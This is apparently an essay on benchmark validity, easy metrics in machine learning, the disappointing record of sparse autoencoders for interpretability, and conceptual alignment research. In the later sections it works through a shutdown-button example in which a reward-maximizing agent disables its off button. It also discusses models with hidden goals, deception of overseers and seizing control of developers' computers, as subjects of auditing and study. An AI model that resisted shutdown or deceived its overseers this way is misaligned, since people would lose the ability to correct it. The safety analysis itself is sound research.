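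The designers of these benchmarks favored answers that a program can check. Exact matching, in which a program compares the answer with a stored one, was the only scoring method for 40.7% of the benchmarks, while 1.8% relied solely on human ratings. Designers also chose questions for convenience, taking all of them from sources already at hand for 12.3% of the benchmarks and some of them for another 27.0%. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it is weak evidence of how well the model handles large numbers.

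Among the benchmarks that defined what they measured, 47.8% used a contested definition, as tests of "harmlessness" often do. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark was valid. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest had little way to tell whether a higher score reflected a better model or chance.

The review gives every benchmark equal weight, regardless of how widely it is used, so it doesn't show how much research these faults affect. When two experts read the same paper, they agreed only moderately. Exact matching works well for marking arithmetic, but it is a problem when researchers choose it to measure something broader, like reasoning, because the answers are easy to mark.

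*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a statistical check of whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to measure. If several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the others, and scores on these benchmarks should agree more closely with one another than with scores on unrelated tests. If a mathematics benchmark predicted scores on a history quiz as well as it predicted scores on other mathematics benchmarks, it would probably be measuring general ability.

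### Which tests researchers use

Koch and colleagues studied dataset use in 26,691 papers from 133 areas of machine learning. For each area they calculated a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally often and close to 1 if they nearly all use the same one. The median in 2020 was 0.60. With their correction for small samples, an area would get that score if researchers had used its four datasets 70, 10, 10 and 10 times. The coefficient had risen by about 0.11 since 2015, after allowing for the size and age of each area. The trend was weaker in research on language.

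Researchers often used a well-known dataset instead of one made for their problem. Only 7.5% of papers on generating images used datasets designed for that purpose. This looks like a streetlight effect, though a collection of photographs can serve several purposes well. Datasets created at twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

In *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025) find that influence over benchmarks remains concentrated, even though many more organizations now make AI models. Three countries produce 83% of benchmarks, and the Gini coefficient for institutions' influence is 0.89. This figure isn't comparable with the 0.60 because it measures whose benchmarks attract citations and attention from programmers, while the 0.60 measures how researchers in one area spread their work across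 tests.

Not every field has converged on a few benchmarks. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) examined 152 papers on AI models that analyze data about the Earth's surface, such as satellite images. The papers used 401 benchmarks, and the three most popular accounted for only 10.6% of the evaluations. The number of benchmarks that appeared in just one paper grew from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025. With results spread across so many benchmarks, researchers can't easily tell which model is best.

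To show that research is drifting toward what machines can check, someone would have to count the papers that report no score and find that their share has fallen for reasons unrelated to the papers' importance. Concentration on a few datasets doesn't show this, because a researcher who switches from an obscure benchmark to a famous one was already doing checkable work.

The evidence that researchers are rewarded for building benchmarks is also mixed. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) compared papers that introduced safety benchmarks for language models with papers that didn't. The benchmark papers received more stars on GitHub, where programmers mark code they like, but citations did not differ significantly.

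Mockus, Rigby and Abreu argue in *The Software Engineering Research Paradox* that academic incentives favor "reviewer-checkable contributions over deployable value". Researchers study small public projects because reviewers can inspect the code, while many of the field's most useful advances come from companies that can't disclose theirs. Mockus and his coauthors fear that academics will keep publishing papers that practitioners no longer read. The paper lists symptoms of this problem but doesn't measure them, and it concerns checking by reviewers rather than machines. Still, it suggests that ease of checking can influence research even where no leaderboard exists.

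### Ideas that pay off late

Lotfi and colleagues argue that benchmarks impose an "exaptation tax" on research. In biology, exaptation happens when a trait that evolved for one purpose later serves another, as some jaw bones did when they became part of the mammalian ear. The main use of an idea can also emerge long after the idea itself. Riemann's non-Euclidean geometry had no physical application in 1854, but sixty years later it was essential to general relativity. A field that rewards only what scores well now makes it harder for such ideas to survive until they are useful.

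Even a small disadvantage could matter a lot over time. Researchers had neural networks for translation in 1997, but the approach became competitive with older statistical methods only around 2014. If a neglected line of work has a 5% chance each year of losing its last researcher, it has a 42% chance of lasting 17 years. With a 10% yearly risk, that chance falls to 17%.

The historical examples are less convincing than the general argument. Neural translation needed faster computers and more data, so its low ranking on the benchmarks of 1997 may have been correct at the time. Lotfi and colleagues also cite the 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The paper didn't claim better images than existing methods, and a reviewer doubted that it was strong enough. But the conference accepted it,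 and it became one of the most cited papers in the field.

All these ideas eventually succeeded, and Lotfi and colleagues concede that nobody can observe the ones that were abandoned. They compare the problem to conservation, where people protect many species because they can't tell which will prove essential. This is a good reason to protect some unfashionable research, but a funder can't use it to decide how much to protect.

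They expect the tax to be highest for questions about whether AI systems are safe or aligned with human values. Whether a photograph contains a bird doesn't depend on who is asking, but people have to work out together what should count as safe. If researchers adopt a benchmark before that happens, they may make progress toward whichever definition caught on first.

### What benchmarks do well, and what other research lacks

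Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, is an awkward case for critics of benchmarks because a benchmark helped this neglected approach gain acceptance. It was unfashionable until 2012, when a neural network achieved a striking result on ImageNet, a benchmark for recognizing what is in a photograph. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says there was "a lot of stigma" around the approach, and that without such benchmarks the field might have taken many more years to accept it. Lotfi and colleagues reply that the benchmark could have this effect only because a few researchers had kept working on neural networks while the field favored other methods. The two accounts are compatible, since those researchers could have developed the approach and the benchmark result could then have persuaded the rest of the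 field.

Benchmarks also expose false claims. A program that has memorized its training examples can look good in a demonstration, but it will fail on test data held out from training. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, describes how researchers came to rank methods by their results on held-out data, and credits benchmarks with a central role in the progress of deep learning.

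Benchmarks also help researchers outside rich institutions. Koch and colleagues note that rich institutions can pay to collect and label the data, which anyone can then use to compete. Diaz-Rodriguez points out that this advantage has shrunk now that top scores often require expensive computing.

Shared tests also speed up progress because researchers can see at once which changes help. Lotfi and colleagues cite the statistician David Donoho, who attributes much of the field's pace to shared data, shared code and open competition. They also quote a reply by Benjamin Recht, who compares machine learning to a huge evolutionary search that fixates on goals it can approach in small steps and ignores the others. This is close to a definition of the streetlight effect, though Recht concedes Donoho's point that the search is fast.

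Hard-to-verify research lacks most of these benefits. A mistaken conceptual argument can survive for years if no critic takes the time to refute it. Conceptual work doesn't require a data center, which helps outsiders, but an unknown author has no score to point to and must persuade a busy expert to read the argument. Reputation therefore probably matters more. When two papers give different answers to the same conceptual question, a newcomer often has no quick way to tell which one to build on.

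Diaz-Rodriguez suggests a way to recover some of these benefits without a leaderboard. Researchers would work out a "signature" for each idea, a pattern that should appear in real models if the idea is right, and design an experiment to look for it. For example, mathematicians had proved that a linear approximation exactly describes how an infinitely wide neural network learns. If this result is relevant to real networks, they should follow the approximation early in training, and wider ones should follow it more closely. Lee and colleagues tested this in 2019 on networks that classify images, and found the pattern. Such a test can refute an idea even if the idea has never improved a score. But an argument about what people should want from an AI system may have no signature, because it may predict nothing about how any model behaves.

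## How easy metrics misled work on sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers study the calculations an AI model performs between reading a question and answering it. Many hope to use this work to audit models, for example to find out whether a model is deceiving its users when its written answers give no sign of it. Their research makes testable predictions, but they have struggled to find a good way to score it. To score an explanation of a model's reasoning directly, they would need a list of the concepts the model uses, and nobody has one.

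From 2023, much of the field worked on sparse autoencoders and judged them by scores that can be computed without knowing the true concepts. By early 2025, several groups had tried them on practical tasks, where simpler methods usually did better.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

While a language model reads a word, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called its activity. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers. A single number rarely means much, because it may be high for several unrelated subjects. A common explanation is that the model stores more concepts than the list has numbers. Each concept gets a direction, meaning a pattern across the whole list, and only a few concepts are in use at a time.

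A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover those concepts by rewriting the activity as a few active features. It works in two steps:

1. The encoder turns the activity x into a much longer list of feature strengths, f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁). ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most features can be off.
2. The decoder adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength, to rebuild the activity: x̂ = W₂f + b₂.

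Training adjusts the numbers in W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared error in the rebuilt activity. The second is the sum of the feature strengths, weighted by λ. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each feature and try to say what it represents. Early autoencoders had features for DNA sequences and legal terminology, which made the method look very promising.

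But the formula favors features that rebuild the activity with the smallest penalty, and these aren't always the right ones. Suppose a model has one direction for "mammal" and another for "pig", at right angles and each of length 1. For a text about pigs, the autoencoder can turn on both features at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. Or it can use a single feature that points along the sum of the two directions. At strength √2, that feature rebuilds the activity just as well, for a penalty of only about 1.41λ. Training therefore favors using the single feature and leaving the "mammal" feature off for pigs.

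This problem, called feature absorption, also occurs in real models. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes how a feature for words that start with S might respond to 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%. An auditor who relied on such a feature would have no warning about the exceptions.

### The scores researchers used

Four proxies have been common:

- **Active features.** The average number of features that are on at once. Fewer should be easier to understand, and researchers usually aim for between 20 and 200.
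- **Reconstruction error.** The size of ‖x − x̂‖², often reported as the share of the variation in x that the rebuilt version captures.
- **Loss recovered.** How well the language model still predicts text when researchers replace a layer's activity with the rebuilt version.
- **Automated interpretability.** A language model reads texts that activate a feature and describes what they have in common. A judge model then uses the description to predict which other texts will activate it.

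Loss recovered needs an example. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next word, so lower is better. Suppose the loss is 3.0 normally, 10.0 if researchers set the layer's activity to zero, and 3.35 with the rebuilt activity. Then

loss recovered = (10.0 − 3.35) / (10.0 − 3.0) = 6.65 / 7.0 = 95%

This score looks nearly perfect because the comparison is with a model that has lost a whole layer. If the damaged model's loss were 5.0 instead of 10.0, the same autoencoder would score only 82.5%. The extra 0.35 in loss can also be a serious drop in ability. It lowers the typical probability the model gives to the correct next word from 5.0% to 3.5%. If developers need ten times as much computing power to lower a model's loss by a tenth, the rebuilt activity makes the model about as good as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

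Automated interpretability scores can also be misleadingly high. In SAEBench, the judge sees 14 texts for each feature, ten of which are random and usually won't activate it. A judge that always predicted no activation would be right about 71% of the time, so a score of 84% is only about 13 points above that baseline.

An average interpretability score also ignores how much each feature contributes to the reconstruction. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind imagine an autoencoder in which most features detect particular pairs of words and a few opaque ones reconstruct the rest of the model's activity. In an autoencoder with 73,728 features for Gemma-2-2B, 2,304 opaque features could reconstruct the activity perfectly. The other 97% could be easy to interpret but nearly irrelevant to the reconstruction. Such an autoencoder would score badly on sparsity because far too many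 features would be active, so using several proxies together can sometimes reveal a flaw that one of them misses.

### Better scores without better features

Between October 2023 and December 2024, researchers published eight designs for sparse autoencoders. In 2024, for instance, *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, presented its design as an improvement on the usual ways of training. According to Karvonen and colleagues, most researchers doing such work mainly tested whether a design lowered the reconstruction error for a given number of active features. They point out that an autoencoder with unlimited features could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature at a time, but it would do so by having a separate feature for every possible pattern of activity, and nobody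 would learn anything from it.

SAEBench, an attempt to measure more of what researchers wanted, applied eight metrics to over 200 autoencoders of seven designs. One test checks whether changing a few features can make a model output that Paris is in Japan while still outputting that Parisians speak French. A design called Matryoshka, which learns broad and narrow features at several levels, did best on most tests of whether features separate concepts, even though it was slightly worse at reconstructing the model's activity. Anyone who compared designs by reconstruction alone would have rejected it. Adding features raised scores for loss recovered and interpretability, but made most designs worse at separating concepts.

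Some of the new metrics were also unreliable. Chanin (2026) audited six of the SAEBench evaluations in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Two of them test whether removing a concept's features affects that concept and nothing else. At some settings, both gave lower scores the longer an autoencoder trained. On artificial data with known features, one of them ranked a perfect autoencoder below 11 of 35 imperfect ones. Part of Matryoshka's advantage came from these two metrics, though it also scored highest on others that did better in the audit.

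Chanin also trained four similar versions of the Matryoshka design, each from three random starting points. Only seven of 34 metrics reliably distinguished the versions, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. This helps explain why reconstruction attracted so much effort. Researchers can see clearly from the reconstruction error whether a small change helped, while the metrics closer to the real goal give them mostly noise.

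Interpretability scores have a different weakness, which is that they can be high even when the model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, the features scored about as well as those from the trained models. This is probably because text has structure of its own, and some of it survives a random network. For example, a feature that responds only to one particular word is easy to describe, whether or not the model has learned anything about the word.

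In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as abstract concepts should, while those in random models stayed simple. Karvonen and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that autoencoders for the trained model were much better at detecting labeled concepts, although their interpretability scores were only slightly higher. So the autoencoders had picked up something the trained model had learned, but the most popular measure of interpretability barely reflected it.

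*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested reconstruction on artificial activity built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four autoencoder designs captured about 71% of the variation, but three of them found only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth found 43%.

On real models, they compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose features stayed partly random. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.69 for detecting concepts, while the ordinary ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. But one of the partly random versions still had a lot of room to learn, because each feature's direction could turn by up to 37 degrees during training. The artificial data therefore give stronger evidence that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features.

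### Tests against practical uses

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested two things an auditor might want to do with a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. One was using the model's activity to detect the concept in a text. The other, called steering, was changing that activity to make the model bring the concept up. They used 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma models.

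| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model in words (prompting) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Further training (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| Autoencoder, automatic labels | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. For steering, a judge model rated each reply from 0 to 2 on fluency, following the instruction and including the concept, and a zero on any of these made the whole score zero. "Difference in means" is a very simple method that subtracts the average activity for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it.

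The last two rows show that poor labels caused most of the failure at detection. The autoencoders often had a suitable feature, but its automatic description didn't reveal that. Better feature selection didn't improve steering, however.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offered a partial rebuttal in *Steering LLMs?*. They labeled features by comparing them with the tags that Stack Exchange users give their posts, and discarded features that had little influence on the model's output. The remaining features steered the model almost as well as LoRA, but not as well as prompting. However, they kept only the best matches between features and tags, whereas Wu and colleagues sampled from a long list of concepts. Their result therefore shows that autoencoders contain some features that steer well, but not that someone who wants to control a particular concept will find a feature that does so.

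In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether autoencoder features improve detection. A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activity to detect a property of a text, such as whether a headline made the front page. They trained probes on 113 sets of labeled texts. To give autoencoders a fair chance, they included the conditions in which they expected the features to help most, which were when examples were scarce, one class was rare, some labels were wrong or the test texts differed from the training texts. On average, the features gave no advantage in any of these conditions.

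In one failure, a feature that seemed to detect the concept of a living room mostly detected the English phrase "living room". It scored 0.99 on English texts but only 0.64 after the researchers translated them into French.

The comparison also depended on how hard the researchers worked on the alternatives. When every probe used only the last word's activity, autoencoders won on 2.2% of the datasets. Letting the autoencoder probes use the whole text raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when the researchers built an ordinary probe that also used the whole text. They had wanted autoencoders to win, but they admit in a post about the project, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, that promising results "initially tricked" them several times in this way.

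In March 2025, Smith and colleagues published results on a task closer to safety. They tested whether probes could detect harmful requests, including ones disguised with jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's refusals) that hadn't appeared in training. An ordinary linear probe scored above 0.999 on the new jailbreaks. Probes that used one autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. Probes that used about 20 features could, but they did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

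Smith and colleagues decided to lower the priority of research on improving sparse autoencoders. They stress that this result alone would not have changed their minds. Other groups had reported failures in using sparse autoencoders to steer models and remove knowledge from them, and the few clear successes involved rather artificial tasks. The team argues that if sparse autoencoders were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find uses for them.

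All these tests used fairly small open models from 2024 or earlier, so they provide little evidence about how a much larger autoencoder would perform on one of today's leading models.

### Looking for concepts nobody has named

The best defense of sparse autoencoders is that most of these tests measured the wrong use. To train an ordinary probe, someone has to name a concept and collect examples of it. An auditor who suspects a model has a hidden goal can't do that without knowing the goal. An autoencoder produces its features without being told what to look for, so the auditor can read through them for surprises.

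Researchers had good reason to test autoencoders on known concepts, since they could check the answers. But the evaluations then had a streetlight effect of their own, because performance was easiest to score on the tasks where autoencoders were least useful.

Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to find real flaws in datasets. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests detected question marks. All the harmful requests in their data were instructions rather than questions, so a probe could have scored well without recognizing harm. They fixed the data before running the main test, and the fix also helped the linear probe. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that marked some sentences as ungrammatical when a standard dataset labeled them as correct, and the feature was often right.

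Kantamneni and colleagues later found the same kinds of errors by checking which texts most strongly activated an ordinary probe. Autoencoders were convenient for this work but may not have been necessary.

Audits are closer to what researchers originally wanted. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded. Their tools included sparse autoencoders, but they could also search the training data and question the model, so the exercise doesn't show how much the autoencoders added. Despite their negative results, Smith and colleagues regard auditing and debugging mysterious behavior as promising uses of sparse autoencoders.

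The newer evidence weakens this defense, though. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, autoencoders found the common features and missed the rare ones. A goal that a model acts on only in unusual circumstances would probably be a rare feature. Chanin also cites a finding that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features. An auditor can investigate a suspicious feature, but finding none is weak evidence that a model is safe.

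### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, December 2025) described how Google DeepMind's interpretability team had changed its approach over the previous year. The team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer models and now worked on specific safety problems. It measured progress with proxy tasks, which are tests on current models that stand in for problems researchers expect to matter later.

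A project can start from a proxy task, or from curiosity with a time limit and a proxy task at the end to check that the researchers have learned something real. In either case, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning, and inventing new ones only when those fail.

Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, says Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead. Not everyone has followed Nanda into pragmatic interpretability. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) put the number of full-time researchers working on it at 30 to 60, in a field that Wiblin says has grown to hundreds.

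Reconstruction error compares autoencoders only with other autoencoders, so one of them always comes out ahead. Testing them on a practical task fixes this, because other methods can be compared too. When the task was to catch harmful requests, a probe that needs little compute did better than the autoencoders. A method can therefore fail this kind of test outright, and researchers can find that out in months.

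Proxy tasks only approximate the real goal, and researchers are limited to the ones they know how to score. The linear probe scored over 0.999, so another method could hardly do better, however much insight that method gave into the model. The autoencoders' failure on that task usefully shows that they weren't needed there, but deeper understanding could still help against a model that hid its intentions well enough to fool a probe.

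*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticizes the approach as an unstable compromise: "Either commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric." It argues that researchers who care only about the metric have no reason to prefer interpretability tools, and that those who want understanding shouldn't drop an idea because it doesn't improve a score this year. The advice to start with simple methods answers the first objection, since researchers who follow it abandon interpretability tools whenever something easier works. The second is harder to answer, because a time limit on curiosity-driven work will sometimes end a project just before it would have produced results.

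Another critic argues in *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* that complete understanding of a model might one day guarantee that it reports its beliefs honestly, whereas better probes only strengthen existing defenses. But this compares what complete understanding might achieve with what probes achieve now, and the record of sparse autoencoders gives little reason to expect such guarantees soon.

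Exercises with planted secrets, like Anthropic's, may be the best available compromise. One team knows the secret and can score the result, while the other has to discover it. Planted goals could be easier to find than goals that arise on their own in training, so these exercises are also a proxy. But they test the ability auditors need, unlike reconstruction error or a set of labeled texts.

### Drift, Goodhart's law or a failed bet

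Goodhart's law fits part of the story well. Training optimizes a measure, and the "mammal" feature that ignores pigs lowers the penalty without representing the concept properly. Something similar seems to have happened among researchers, who spent years improving one score with little gain in what it was supposed to stand for. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the eight designs published up to the end of 2024 and found that newer ones were slightly better for probing, but the trend was not statistically significant.

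The artificial data suggest, though, that reconstruction may never have been a good sign that an autoencoder had found the right features. If so, the mistake was to trust it in the first place, and Goodhart's law, which describes good measures that are spoiled when people pursue them, may not be the right diagnosis.

The evidence that easy metrics changed what researchers chose to study is weaker. Kantamneni and colleagues note that, despite all the work on sparse autoencoders, few papers had shown them helping with a practical task, and surprisingly few had shown them failing. This could mean that researchers had shifted their attention from understanding models to improving a score, or that they were improving a new tool before relying on it, as people normally do. Smith and colleagues suspect that the field invested too much in autoencoders, but call this speculation. To show that the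 metrics changed the research, someone would have to estimate what these researchers would have studied if reconstruction had been harder to measure.

An ordinary failed bet explains most of what happened. Researchers had a plausible theory of how models store concepts, and the benefits would have been enormous if it had worked. They did not defend it for long. Nanda helped write the gated autoencoder paper, and also SAEBench, the probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues, and Google DeepMind's report of negative results. That report came out less than a year and a half after the first of the eight designs. Auditing remains a possible use, so the bet has not failed completely.

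Easy metrics probably delayed the disappointing results, because researchers could report an improvement on them with each new design. But the tests that changed their minds were not especially difficult to run. Once good autoencoders were publicly available, comparing them with ordinary probes took little more than labeled texts and logistic regression, a standard, decades-old statistical method.

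## Why conceptual alignment research may lose out

Interpretability researchers learned that sparse autoencoders were disappointing by comparing them with simpler methods on tasks with known answers. Some questions in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, don't allow such a comparison. In conceptual alignment research, people try to work out what alignment requires and which assumptions hold, mainly by argument. If funders and newcomers prefer results they can check, and AI agents make those results easier to produce, conceptual work could lose people and attention even if alignment depends on it.

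### Two questions that no program can mark

An AI system that accepts correction would presumably let people switch it off, but a system that pursues a goal has a reason to resist being switched off. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists this difficulty among the core alignment problems.

Suppose an agent gets 10 points for finishing a task and none if people press its off button first, which has a 50% chance of happening. It can expect 5 points if it leaves the button alone. If it loses only 1 point by disabling the button, it can expect 9 that way, so it will disable it. If the designer also gives it 10 points for being shut down, it gets 10 either way and has no reason to disable the button. But it also has no reason to keep the button working, and wouldn't give up even a tenth of a point to repair it. If the designer gives it 12 points for being shut down, it will try to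 get itself switched off.

Mathematicians can prove theorems about such agents, and Lean can check the proofs. But no program can check whether indifference to a button is what people mean by accepting correction, or whether real AI systems behave like an agent that maximizes points. An agent that leaves the button alone might still mislead the people who decide when to press it. A misformalized theorem can be compared with the original, but a formal definition of accepting correction has no original to compare it with, because nobody has yet worked out what it should be.

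Good behavior in tests may not carry over to situations that no test can stage. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that a model can do well on the measure used in training "yet act unsafely in a different setting". If a model behaves well in all of 10,000 tests, and the situations it meets later resemble those tests, its developers can be 95% confident that it will misbehave in at most about 3 in 10,000 of them. That calculation doesn't cover situations unlike the tests, such as one in which the model could take control of its developer's computers and nobody could stop it. Developers can't safely stage that situation, and if they simulate it, the model might notice. They have to rely on argument to decide which differences between the tests and reality matter.

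### Why experts disagree about the answers

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), from the same institute, distinguishes crisp tasks, on which experts reliably agree, from fuzzy tasks, on which reasonable experts may differ. Some fuzzy tasks cause no trouble. Anyone can see whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't define a bus exactly. The paper is about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an experiment on today's models implies about a much more capable one, or which lines of research deserve more effort.

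Physicists have made bad judgments too. In the 19th century they widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a substance that supposedly carried light waves, until experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity led them to abandon it. But in alignment, researchers could discover a mistake through the release of a dangerous system, so they have to choose between arguments before they have decisive evidence.

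Alignment theorists don't agree on which problems are the hard ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano are two of the best known, and Christiano once published a list of 27 points on which he disagreed with Yudkowsky.

Some disputes are partly about words. Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, separates conceptual rigor, which means clear terms and assumptions, from epistemic rigor, which establishes scientific knowledge, and operational rigor, which makes systems perform reliably. One group of researchers described GPT-4 as an early form of general intelligence, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun said current systems were not as smart as a cat. Nguyen suggests they had different aspects of intelligence in mind, such as the range of tasks a system can do and its ability to plan. Using a separate word for each aspect would make the dispute more precise but would not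 settle it.

Nguyen argues that operational rigor dominates modern AI. Conceptual papers, which have no score to point to, are therefore at a disadvantage.

### Wentworth's argument

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth used the joke about the drunk and the streetlight to criticize his own field. He argued that most researchers work on easy problems instead of those likely to determine whether humanity survives.

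Selection is the largest reason. Wentworth imagines two newcomers to alignment research, Alice and Bob. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check the report. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for another field. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. He gets small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him.

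Suppose 100 newcomers split evenly between hard and easy problems, and each year 40% of those on hard problems give up, compared with 10% of those on easy ones. After three years, 11 people are left on hard problems and 36 on easy ones. The share working on hard problems has fallen from 50% to 23%, though nobody has changed their mind about what matters. Wentworth acknowledges that the same would happen if the easy problems were the right ones to work on. His model shows how a field could drift toward easy problems, but it isn't evidence that alignment research has done so.

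He thinks AI companies add to the selection, because an executive who wants to build powerful AI quickly will favor a safety theorist whose views allow it over one who thinks alignment is too hard for that.

Wentworth also thinks researchers flinch away from hard problems. A third newcomer, Carol, realizes that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. If the system can alter a security camera's pictures, taking more pictures won't reveal a theft. Carol briefly wonders how to manage without trustworthy sensors, sees no way to begin, and turns to an easier version of the problem. She finds a justification only afterwards, for instance that the easier version is a useful step or that future AI will solve the rest.

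Finally, he blames recruitment. He thinks most newcomers come through student clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and lack the technical background to start working on the hard problems. He would prefer people with roughly the skills of someone with a physics PhD.

Wentworth assumes the central claim and links to arguments for it. His evidence for the causes is mostly his own experience, and his account of recruitment seems partly wrong. A commenter from MATS, a large training program for alignment researchers, replied that only about 20% of its recent participants were undergraduates and about half were working professionals.

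### The replies

Some commenters argued nearly the opposite, that the field's great mistake was waiting too long to run experiments. Early arguments about dangerous AI relied on analogies with evolution and on simplifications such as unlimited computing power, and one commenter called the theory built on them a castle in the clouds. Defenders answered that mathematicians and computer scientists often study the infinite case first. Still, people are bad at noticing errors in a long chain of abstract reasoning, and experiments can expose those errors. Tests revealed the weaknesses of sparse autoencoders within about two years, while a theorist can hold a mistaken assumption for far longer.

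A later reviewer of Wentworth's post wrote that much of what he condemns is "correct prioritization by tractability". If one problem is ten times as important as another but a researcher is fifty times less likely to make progress on it, the less important problem is the better choice. Easier problems can also teach researchers something about harder ones. A commenter recalled the criticism, which now looks weak, that neural networks learned only the surface of language and that making them bigger was therefore no progress toward real intelligence.

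Wentworth accepted part of this reply, saying that interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times the time it seems to have. His disagreement with some critics is therefore partly about how soon powerful AI will arrive. Starting with the problems that people can solve may work well if it is decades away, but researchers may never get to the rest if it is a few years away.

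Other critics said researchers can defend their choices. One reported that almost all the alignment researchers they knew claimed to be working on the main problem, and that about 90% were doing work that looked good by that standard. The critic said Wentworth would not be able to talk them out of it. Wentworth replied that when he explains why an approach is insufficient, people usually accept the difficulty but tell him the work is still a useful part of a larger solution.

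That answer could be a rationalization, or it could be true. Wentworth argues that someone who flinches will always find another excuse, so no defense of an agenda could count against his theory. How researchers respond to bad results is better evidence. Google DeepMind's team retreated from sparse autoencoders after such results, which people protecting a comfortable project would be unlikely to do. But the team then turned to proxy tasks, so Wentworth might reply that it had only found a better way to work on easy problems.

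### Work that can be scored and work that must be judged

AI agents could change how much of each kind of alignment research gets done. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) sorts research by how people evaluate it.

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | See whether a score improves | Making a model flatter its users less often |
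| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Testing whether a model trained to write insecure code also misbehaves elsewhere |
| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Defining what an agent is |

Carlsmith classifies research as conceptual by how it is evaluated, not by the kind of thinking it involves. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual advance, but he doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. A question can also change category once researchers can test it. They argued about whether AI systems would deceive their trainers long before any model was capable enough for experiments on the question.

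Research is easier to automate when developers trust their judgments of it, because they can train an agent on those judgments and use them to tell whether it is improving. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating normal science, since people have a good record of judging it. People have a much weaker record of judging philosophy, politics and predictions about the distant future, and he worries most about the parts of alignment that resemble these.

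Carlsmith doesn't rule out that conceptual work will be easy to automate. It needs no laboratory, so an agent could do it quickly. Philosophers often agree on which papers are good even when they disagree about the answers, so developers could train AI systems on those judgments of quality. In 2025 he already judged the best AI systems to be better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates.

### An alignment problem with a score

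A 2026 experiment at Anthropic shows what agents can do when alignment research has a score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked agents to find better ways of training a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people and the strong one for a future system that is smarter than they are. The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

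score = (strong model's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy)

The best possible accuracy is what the strong model reaches when it learns from correct answers. A new method that reaches 75% accuracy scores 15/20, or 0.75, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and the best possible accuracy is 80%.

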